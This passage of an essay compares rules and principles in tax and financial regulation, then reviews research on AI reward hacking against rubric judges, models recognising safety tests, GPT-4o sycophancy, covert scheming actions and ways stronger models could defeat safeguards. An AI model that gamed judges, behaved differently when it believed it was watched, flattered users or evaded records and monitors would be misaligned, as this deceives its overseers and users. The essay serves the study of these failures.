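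Canada, for instance, restricts a company's deduction of its past losses after someone acquires control of it, which normally means acquiring a majority of the votes. In the Deans Knight case, an investor used a contract to gain much of that control without the votes. The Supreme Court of Canada refused the deductions in 2023 under a general standard against abusive tax avoidance, which covered a transaction that the majority-vote test had missed.

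Penalties have been a weak point, because a taxpayer who lost often had to repay only the tax saved. In 2024 Canada added a penalty of 25 percent of the saving. Britain adopted its rule in 2013 and added a 60 percent penalty in 2016. Ignoring interest and fees, a scheme now pays on average unless the chance of losing exceeds 80 percent in Canada or 62.5 percent in Britain. Most opinions from Britain's advisory panel have gone against the taxpayer, but the tax authority chooses which cases to pursue, so these opinions are not evidence of how many schemes the rule prevents.

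In July 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the FSA's successors, introduced the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including fair value. The FCA published more than 100 pages of guidance with the Duty, which fits Black's account of how principles attract detail. In 2025 the FCA began to remove older rules that it considered unnecessary now that the Duty was in force.

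An earlier fair-value requirement for insurers shows how such a duty can affect sales. In 2024 firms that sold most of Britain's guaranteed asset protection insurance, which tops up the payout on a written-off car, paused sales after the FCA found that only 6 percent of premiums went to claims, although no rule set a minimum share. But this is one intervention, and the FCA's early work on the Duty consisted mostly of supervision, which leaves less public evidence than fines do. The Duty applied to products still on sale a year before it applied to those closed to new customers, so researchers could compare the two groups' complaints and charges during that year.

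### Where each form holds up

A rule works well when the same situation recurs often and the measured fact is close to the goal and hard to change. Drivers can't easily make 70 miles per hour count as 50, but lawyers can quickly rewrite a lease to get around a rule. Rules also suit firms that neither know nor care what the law is for, because an official can point to the requirement.

Principles need a regulator who can see what happened and is willing to challenge it, a shared understanding of the aim, and penalties that exceed the expected gain from gaming without frightening honest firms. They work badly where regulators are understaffed or too close to the industry. Black recommends rules for common cases and principles to catch those who exploit the gaps. That is sensible where enforcement is competent, but firms will ignore principles that are never enforced.

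Company records could show whether a principle is being applied as a fixed rule. If companies design leases to fit a 90 percent test, many contracts will have payments with a present value just below 90 percent of the asset's fair value, and few will have payments just above it. That cluster should disappear after a country drops the number, unless auditors still apply it informally. Researchers should also record the penalties and the type of auditor. Jamal and Tan (2010), in *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, varied the type of auditor in an experiment with experienced financial managers.

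Cato Institute's *Do Checklists Make a Difference* compares how the same inspectors treated the same establishments before and after a new health code introduced checklists, using only the items that were otherwise unchanged. A nursing-home regulator could take this design further by randomly assigning homes to 30 broad standards or several hundred detailed ones, with equal inspection hours and fines. Separate researchers would track medicine errors, bedsores and residents' own accounts for several years.

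## What happens when AI systems are trained against many judges and changing criteria

Someone has to decide whether a particular case meets a broad principle. AI developers also need a judge when they train a model to give medical advice or explain research, because no simple test shows whether such an answer is good. They usually have a second AI model judge the answers.

### How training against a judge works

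Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and ask people to mark the better one. They use these choices to train a reward model, which can then score any answer. The language model writes several answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and use best-of-n sampling, in which it writes n answers and they keep the highest-scoring one.

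A newer method replaces the reward model with an LLM judge, a large language model that checks each answer against a rubric for that question. The judge marks each criterion k as met (sₖ = 1) or not met (sₖ = 0), and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose a rubric for a question about a childhood injury gives 3 points for the correct age range, 2 for explaining the cause and 1 for clear organization. An answer that gives the correct age range and is well organized but omits the cause earns 4 of 6 points, or 0.67. If the model's other answers to the question average 0.5, training makes answers like this one more likely.

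A rubric is a composite indicator, and several reward models together form a panel of judges. Researchers can train the same model repeatedly, changing only the number of judges or the choice of criteria, and track quality with a held-out measure. AI training can therefore test indicator portfolios more directly than any school or hospital could.

### Quality rises, peaks and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when developers optimize heavily against a single reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

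The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimization. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far optimization has moved the answers from the model's original ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at 1 when the model writes about 150 answers per question, and falls to 0.66 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 answers per question, then confirmed its prediction for 60,000.

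Ordinary random noise in the proxy (regressional Goodhart) would slow the gold score's growth but could not make it fall. Gao and colleagues infer that either the noise is unusual or another mechanism is also at work. They also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) did not overoptimize more than one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring about more capable systems, though it compares only two sizes.

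Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak gain, but the returns to data diminished quickly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this quantity, 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40 percent. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain.

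### Panels of reward models

A developer can train several reward models and combine their scores instead of improving a single model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores of five models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement, which is a constant λ times the variance of the five scores. The table shows invented scores for three answers, with λ = 0.5.

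| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer, true quality 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fools one model, true quality 2 | 9, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Fools all five, true quality 2 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The average ranks the second answer above the honest one, and the two cautious rules don't. All three rules put the last answer first.

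Coste and colleagues followed the design of the 2022 study, and in some runs they mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. With best-of-n sampling, neither cautious rule overoptimized at up to 12,500 answers per question. With clean labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30 percent higher than those of single models. With noisy labels, they were up to about 75 percent higher, although the plain average overoptimized. When the researchers trained the language model itself, the cautious rules reduced the decline but needed a small penalty for diverging from the original model to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance.

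Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more cautious conclusion, partly from real human preferences. They trained five language models from scratch, differing only in random starting point, and then trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about the answers that optimization selected. On two of the three tasks, two reward models built on different base models chose different answers more than half the time when each picked the best of 16. Reward models built on the same base model tended to overrate the same answers. Ensembles built on five different base models therefore did better than ensembles built on the same base model, and both did better than single reward models.

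Some errors appeared in every member of an ensemble. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. The two studies may differ partly because they defined truth differently. In the simulation by Coste and colleagues, the gold model's scores were the truth, so if it had favored long answers as the smaller models did, that would not have counted as an error.

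These results match the earlier calculation of the effective number of indicators, in which adding similar judges soon stops helping. Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving, who used disagreement within an ensemble to decide which examples to label next. This worked no better than choosing at random.

### A crowd of evaluators and a few known answers

School mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can check a judge's verdicts against them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a small model on such problems without using the answers. An evaluator model was given each solution and asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". The small model's accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, nearly as high as with training on the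 true answers.

The researchers then continued training far beyond that point. Accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. More and more, the solutions offered empty assurances that the answer had to be right or kept repeating the final answer. Next, the researchers averaged the rewards from four evaluators (the model itself and three models from other developers). This made the reward smoother during training, but accuracy still collapsed late because the model found templates that most of the evaluators accepted.

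Rentschler and Roberts found that showing the evaluator a small share of the correct answers worked much better than using many judges. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator saw the correct answers to 10 percent of the problems, and slipped only slightly with 1 percent. They suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness.

Another possible explanation, which they did not test, is that problems with known answers work like random audits. Suppose empty assurances raise the evaluator's probability of "Yes" from 95 to 99 percent, which adds about 0.04 to the reward. If the evaluator knows the correct answer and gives a wrong solution a 0.1 percent probability of "Yes", the reward is about 6.9 lower than for an honest, correct solution. Even if the evaluator knows the answer to only one problem in 100, the average loss of 0.07 exceeds the gain. Developers could use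 this approach in other fields only where they have some answers they can trust, and those are harder to get for medical advice than for arithmetic.

### How models exploit a rubric

Rubrics look harder to game than a single score because they list many specific requirements. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this on medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained the same model with a weak judge and with a strong one, then had three leading models from different companies regrade the answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three outside judges rejected.

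With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits, but the two made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. For instance, both accepted answers that met only part of a multi-part criterion, and both credited claims that an answer only implied. If these judges were combined in a panel, they would therefore still share many errors.

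Better judging did not make up for what the rubrics left out. After medical training with the strong judge, the three outside judges favored the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric. When the same judges compared overall quality without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent of questions.

| Quality | Change after training |
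|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics averaged about 26 criteria per question, yet about 90 percent of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6 percent went to avoiding errors or other faults. Rubric writers can list what a good answer contains much more easily than every way it could mislead, so the criteria left some faults unmeasured, as exams do with curiosity. Mahmoud and colleagues treat this explanation as only plausible because their evidence for it is correlational.

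They also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely the same answers were without it. This difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, the measure tracked the outside judges' scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of when they did. With the weak training judge, that judge's own score kept rising until the end, so it gave no such warning. A developer who can't afford three leading models as judges could use this measure to decide when to stop training.

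Developers don't usually know which biases their judges have, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built one into the reward in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each answer earned a bonus of 0.5 if it contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, a set format, a blessing or self-praise. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. In instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the rewarded words around step 116, the format around step 301 and self-praise around step 478. Exploitation began sooner when good answers already tended to contain the feature early in training.

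The damage could be large. A model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 for one trained without a bonus. In the two settings without exploitation, Wang and colleagues suspect that the model didn't come across the favored feature because it was too rare. A judge that isn't exploited in a short training run may therefore have a flaw that a model would find in a longer one.

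### Rubrics for questions without an answer

Experts take a long time to write a rubric for every question, so developers often have a language model write the rubrics. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested such rubrics on questions that the supplied documents can't answer, where the only honest response is to say so. One question asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents report no trials of prevention. One model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for the answer 0.0 percent, treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. A second model, which had seen the rubric and was trying to score as high as possible, gave that answer and earned 100 points out of 100, while an honest answer earned 36.

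The researchers compared rubrics from eleven models on 150 such questions, counting a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one. Depending on the model, 8 to 26 percent of the rubrics were exploited. On a subset of 45 especially difficult questions, the rate was at least 36 percent for every model but zero for reference rubrics that followed a careful statement of what the documents support. Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of evidence lowered the rate for all three models tested this way, though only one decline was clearly larger than chance.

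The measured rate also depends heavily on which model decides whether an answer is dishonest. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only this model. Three different models found 33, 67 and 76 percent of the rubrics exploited. The comparison can't show which model was right.

Developers can also look for loopholes in their rubrics before training begins, much as Manheim recommends pre-gaming a metric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this with one AI agent that looks for bad answers that get full marks and another that repairs the rubric. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. The repaired rubric checks the location too. The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time, compared with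 74.0 percent for the best rival method. Models trained on them did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

### Changing the criteria at every step

A developer can also rotate the criteria during training, so that no criterion counts every time. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random part of each rubric whenever they calculated a reward:

R = (m₁w₁s₁ + m₂w₂s₂ + …) / (m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + …)

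Here mₖ is 1 if the draw keeps criterion k and 0 if it drops it. Every draw keeps at least three criteria. The same draw applies to all 16 answers the model writes to a question, so the comparison among them stays fair. Each training step uses a new draw.

Dropping criteria at random does not reduce a trick's average reward. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria, and a tidy bulleted opening satisfies one of them whatever the answer says. With the full rubric, the trick adds 1/6 to the score every time. If three criteria are dropped at each step, it adds 1/3 on half of the steps and nothing on the rest, which also averages 1/6. Rotating criteria must therefore work differently from hiding weights, which relies on a dislike of risk.

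Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from noise in learning. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by 3 points on a single criterion, another leads by 1 point on each of three, and a random draw drops each criterion with probability one half. Both leads average 1.5 points, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the first and 0.87 for the second. The noise should slow the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion more than it slows broad improvement. The researchers offer this only as an intuition, and the calculation leaves out a later step in which the algorithm rescales the rewards.

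The experiments tested the method on models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using medical and science rubrics that averaged 30 and 27 criteria. A cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, provided the rewards. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of questions with different rubrics. The stronger judge costs at least 20 times as much to run, which is why developers seldom train against such models.

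Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge rose to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 16.4 points when half of the criteria were dropped. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for this model, in percent.

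| | No dropout | 30 percent dropped | 50 percent dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, highest score | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medical, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, highest score | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Rotation slowed the decline but did not stop it. A developer who used the stronger judge to stop the ordinary science run at its peak would have had a model that scored about ten points above the dropout run's later average. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed.

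Randomly dropping criteria helped less when too many were dropped. On medical questions, dropping 60 percent gave a slightly lower score late in training than dropping none. A version of a rival method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a model's answers differ most scored 1.2 points below ordinary training. This may be because it put more pressure on the criteria that the model was learning to game.

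Near-duplicate criteria weaken rotation. If three criteria all reward a step-by-step layout and each is dropped independently with probability one half, the incentive for that layout disappears only one time in eight. Dropping the three as a block removes it half the time. In the main comparison, dropping criteria in blocks scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping them individually, at every model size and in both subjects.

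### How far to trust the dropout results

Almost every figure comes from a single training run. The only setting with repeated runs was the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with half of the criteria dropped. Its two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1 in the later steps, compared with 23.2 for the run without dropout. The large science gains for the biggest model may well be real, but the medical gains of 1 to 3 points are no bigger than the difference between these two runs, which used the same settings.

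The stronger judge is also a proxy. It might mark down long, heavily formatted answers regardless of content, and its scores would then fall as the model adopted that style. Strictness alone would not make the curve fall, because it would lower every score by a similar amount. The answers do suggest that quality fell. Late in training without dropout, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. Human experts have not confirmed the size of the decline.

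A larger study could start with that check, having doctors and scientists grade answers from the peak and the end of training without knowing which were which. If their grades fell less than the stronger judge's, part of the measured collapse would reflect that judge's scoring bias. The study would also need repeated runs, roughly ten per setting to reliably detect a 2-point gain, judging by the few repeats available.

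To test whether rotation itself helps, researchers could train another group on the full rubric and add as much random noise to the rewards as dropout does. If that group did as well as the dropout group, the benefit would come from noisier learning. They should also rotate the judges, because Rubric Dropout changes the criteria but keeps the same judge. A model can therefore still exploit any weakness in how that judge reads answers, such as giving credit for claims an answer only implies. Comparing training that rotates criteria, judges, both or neither would show which change matters more, and repeating the comparison on much larger models would show whether the benefit holds when the model can search more widely.

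## Whether hidden tests and human judgment still work on capable AI models

Changing the criteria at every training step helps little if the model can tell a later safety test from real use and behaves differently during the test. The ability to recognize a test is called evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's cars recognized emissions tests from a few sensor readings. A language model can use anything in the test as a clue, including fake data or a request that no real customer would make.

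### Measuring whether a model recognizes a test

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often it mentions a test. The count is a minimum, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down. Developers can look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity, which outsiders usually can't inspect in commercial models. Researchers can also show a model a finished conversation and ask whether it came from a test.

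*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 conversations from evaluations apart from 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions per conversation, such as whether the requester already seemed to know what a good answer would look like. The conversation's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. Given one conversation of each kind, the models scored the evaluation higher 76 to 89 percent of the time, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 50 percent. In each commercial family, the newest model did best.

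Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, assuming the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. A model can also seem better or worse at spotting tests depending on which AI wrote the sample conversations. In a separate comparison, all six models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

### The rates developers report

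Developers' published rates measure different things. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in an OpenAI safety test with their behavior on similar real tasks. The test checks whether an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) respects warnings it encounters. The first two rows of the table give figures from this study as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

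The other rows cover Claude models from Anthropic, another AI developer, and come from its system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the recent figures, and *Evaluation Awareness* (hugobowne) summarizes the figure for Mythos Preview.

| Model | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
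| Six models in the OpenAI study | Test runs in which the written reasoning mentions a test | 57.0–83.7% |
| The same six models | Real tasks in which the written reasoning mentions a test | 4.6–23.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which internal signs of test awareness are linked to a concrete choice | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 | The same | 36%, 35% and 32% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts in which internal signs suggest that the model thinks it may be in a test | About 29% |

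The 43 percent figure excludes transcripts in which Mythos 5.2 noticed the test but did not seem to act on it, so the model probably recognized tests more often. In a post, cheema complains that the system card does not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

Test awareness seems to be rising in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Neo Research found this ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

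A model may also mention tests less often without becoming less aware of them. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's measure of voiced test awareness. But Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, says further analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Ivanov reports that Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models, cited this awareness as a reason it could not properly assess whether Opus 4.6 behaved as intended.

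The six models also suspected a test in up to 23.5 percent of real tasks. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A model that mistakes real work for a simulation could therefore do damage.

### What a passed test is worth

A developer who runs 300 tests has a 95 percent chance of catching a model that cheats on 1 percent of tasks, if the model can't recognize the tests. If it recognizes 90 percent of them and never cheats on those, only 30 tests can catch it, and the chance falls to 26 percent. Getting back to 95 percent would take 3,000 tests, and no number is enough if the model recognizes them all.

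In the OpenAI study, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in similar real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This contradicts the example's assumption that models behave better when they recognize a test. What a model thought the test was for seemed to matter most. Runs succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its materials. The difference is presumably because an unexpected warning can look like a planted instruction.

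To find out whether the guesses caused the difference, Hsu and Arnesen told models about the test. Telling them only that it was an evaluation had no significant effect, but naming the right purpose or a wrong one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. The tests matched real tasks only approximately, and six models are a small sample. OpenAI adds that models with better test results also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still help rank models even though it did not accurately predict how each would behave.

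Other evidence fits the usual worry that capable models behave better when they recognize a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs without the sentence and 7 percent with it. For the older Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 percent. peralice calls the results, which come from a few days' work on one task, very tentative.

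Researchers in India told ten mostly older models either that their answers might be monitored or that they would not be. Averaged over 32 values, such as sympathy, the models followed a rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often when told they might be monitored, according to Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' remarks about tests had little effect on their behavior, and another that found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

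A developer therefore can't correct test scores by applying a standard discount, because even the direction of the error varies. When a model passes a test it recognized, the pass shows that it knows what the evaluator wants and can do it. But the pass is weak evidence that the model will do the same when it thinks nobody is checking.

### Making tests look real

Developers are trying to make tests harder for models to recognize. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests built from real conversations with identifying details removed. A new model continues each conversation from the point where the original model did. If the task involves tools, another model imitates them, using a snapshot of the files and a record of the original replies. One inconsistent reply can reveal the imitation. OpenAI also warns that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look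 artificial to the next.

Li and colleagues found that the style of the AI that wrote a conversation can also reveal the conversation's origin. The differences between AI families remained after they replaced up to nine final messages in real conversations. They recommend using real conversations from the same family as the model under test.

Anthropic builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company accepts that its measures of whether models recognize they are being tested are imperfect, and it plans to keep using other evidence. Keeping scoring methods secret can also lead a model to look for them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation tried to find out how it scored them.

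Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during tests as it did with real users. Suppressing the recognition may be harder if the difference in behavior developed without deliberate training.

Developers can also monitor models during real work, which, like continuous air monitoring, leaves no test schedule to exploit. Monitoring doesn't require disguising a test as real work, but rare failures take a long time to appear and may cause harm when they do. OpenAI therefore also runs auditor agents, AI systems that keep altering a task to provoke misbehavior. These have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI also reports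 that models that improved on tests built from observed failures were safer in real use. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that a test can predict behavior when it closely resembles a real failure.

### When testers and numbers disagreed about GPT-4o

Human judgment doesn't depend on keeping a test secret, but it helps only if an organization listens to it when the numbers look good. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

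OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

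Adding an indicator can make a flattering answer score higher overall than an honest one. Suppose the flattering answer scores 1 point lower on the main signal but 2 points higher on user ratings. If the ratings carry 20 percent of the weight, its total is 0.4 points lower than the honest answer's. If they carry 40 percent, its total is 0.2 points higher.

Before the launch, OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, since some were more concerned about tone and style. No evaluation at that stage tracked sycophancy. OpenAI chose to launch because users had responded well. It completed the release on Friday, April 25, saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday began restoring the previous version,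 which took about a day.

OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even if it can't measure them exactly and user tests look good.

The testers noticed something that the metrics didn't capture, but a single case can't show how often such unease is justified. If testers have doubts about half of all updates, a company that blocks every one they doubt will lose many good ones. The company could measure how often testers are right by recording their opinions before each release and comparing them with later complaints. The metrics also came partly from human judgment, but users gave quick approval to answers that pleased them, while the expert testers had spent much longer with the model.

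### Judges who are persuaded

Training a model to win human approval can make human judgment of its answers less reliable. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reading questions and programming tasks that people judged in limited time. After training on human feedback, the models were correct no more often, but the judges accepted their answers more often, including more of the wrong ones. The models were weaker than today's, and judges with more time might have done better.

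In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models in four experiments with 6,923 people. Most of the researchers are from Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In three of the experiments, participants rated a policy position, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points more than champion debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In the fourth, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence.

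The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much the conversation changed opinions better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims barely affected whether they thought their partner had made things up.

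These participants were not professional evaluators, and a policy opinion has no correct answer to check. The effect also faded, from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but an evaluator usually decides soon after reading, when the effect is strongest. The findings suggest precautions for anyone who judges AI work, such as limiting the length of the system's explanations, checking a few claims independently before reading the rest, and waiting before giving a verdict. The participants weren't checking finished work, so these precautions still need to be tested.

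### Teaching a model principles

When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company concluded that stating its goals was not enough without good evaluations to back them.

Anthropic relies more openly on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its Claude models. It is 84 pages long and mainly addresses Claude itself (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). The earlier version was a list of simple principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. The new one explains the reasons for each expectation, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than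 mechanically follow specific rules".

Anthropic uses its constitution to create training examples and rank answers, and it keeps fixed rules for extreme cases, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). It fixes rules where an error would be catastrophic and leaves ordinary cases to judgment, which nearly reverses Black's advice to regulators to write rules for common cases.

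The Model Spec also contains broad principles, but it depends more on an explicit ranking of instructions. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of developers who build products on its models, then users' requests. A ranking settles some conflicts without judgment, but it helps less when two instructions from the same source conflict.

OpenAI and Apollo Research tested a written specification narrower than the Model Spec. They trained models to read and reason about rules against scheming, which means pretending to behave as intended while pursuing other aims. They then counted covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information that mattered to the task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini, though a few serious failures remained. OpenAI warned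 that part of the improvement might have come from the models becoming better at recognizing tests.

Anthropic's evidence has the same weakness. Sonnet 5 followed the constitution better than its predecessor, but it also mentioned tests more often. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.8 followed the constitution well and that hints of evaluation awareness and reasoning about graders had only modest effects on its behavior.

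The constitution says Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training achieved this, developers would no longer need to disguise their tests. Fable 5.2's shortcuts fell from 34 to 7 percent after one added sentence, which suggests that training has not yet achieved this in at least one situation. Developers can easily check by running the same task with and without such a sentence, although a careful model might recognize both versions as tests.

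None of these results shows whether reasons work better than rules. The 2025 study had no group trained on a different kind of document, and successive Claude models differ in many other ways. A developer could test this by training copies of one model for the same number of steps, some on detailed rules and some on the reasons behind them. The developer could then compare both groups in situations that neither document mentions and where an outsider can verify the results.

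### When the judge is weaker than the model

Some safeguards lose force as models become more capable than their evaluators. Others need only one reliable fact that the model can't change.

| Safeguard | What the evaluator needs | How a stronger model could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Running a program or checking a calculation | A way to get the result | By finding errors that the check does not cover |
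| Records of deleted files or borrowed credentials | Records that the model can't alter | By acting in ways that leave no record |
| Hidden tests | A setting that looks like real use | By noticing details that the test's builder missed |
| Human judgment of advice | The ability to see the flaw in a persuasive answer | By arguing well for a wrong answer |
| Written principles | The ability to tell whether conduct served the purpose | By giving a convincing reason for any choice |

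The first two require an evaluator who is competent, but not more capable than the model, as in the earlier factoring example. Hidden tests don't require an evaluator who is better at the task either, but their builders must be better at faking a setting than the model is at noticing the fakery. Judgment and principles are the most vulnerable to a capable model, because the evaluator has to understand the work well enough to reject a convincing excuse. A weaker judge can still be useful if someone breaks the work into parts the judge can check, but this won't help with advice whose quality depends on how the parts fit together.

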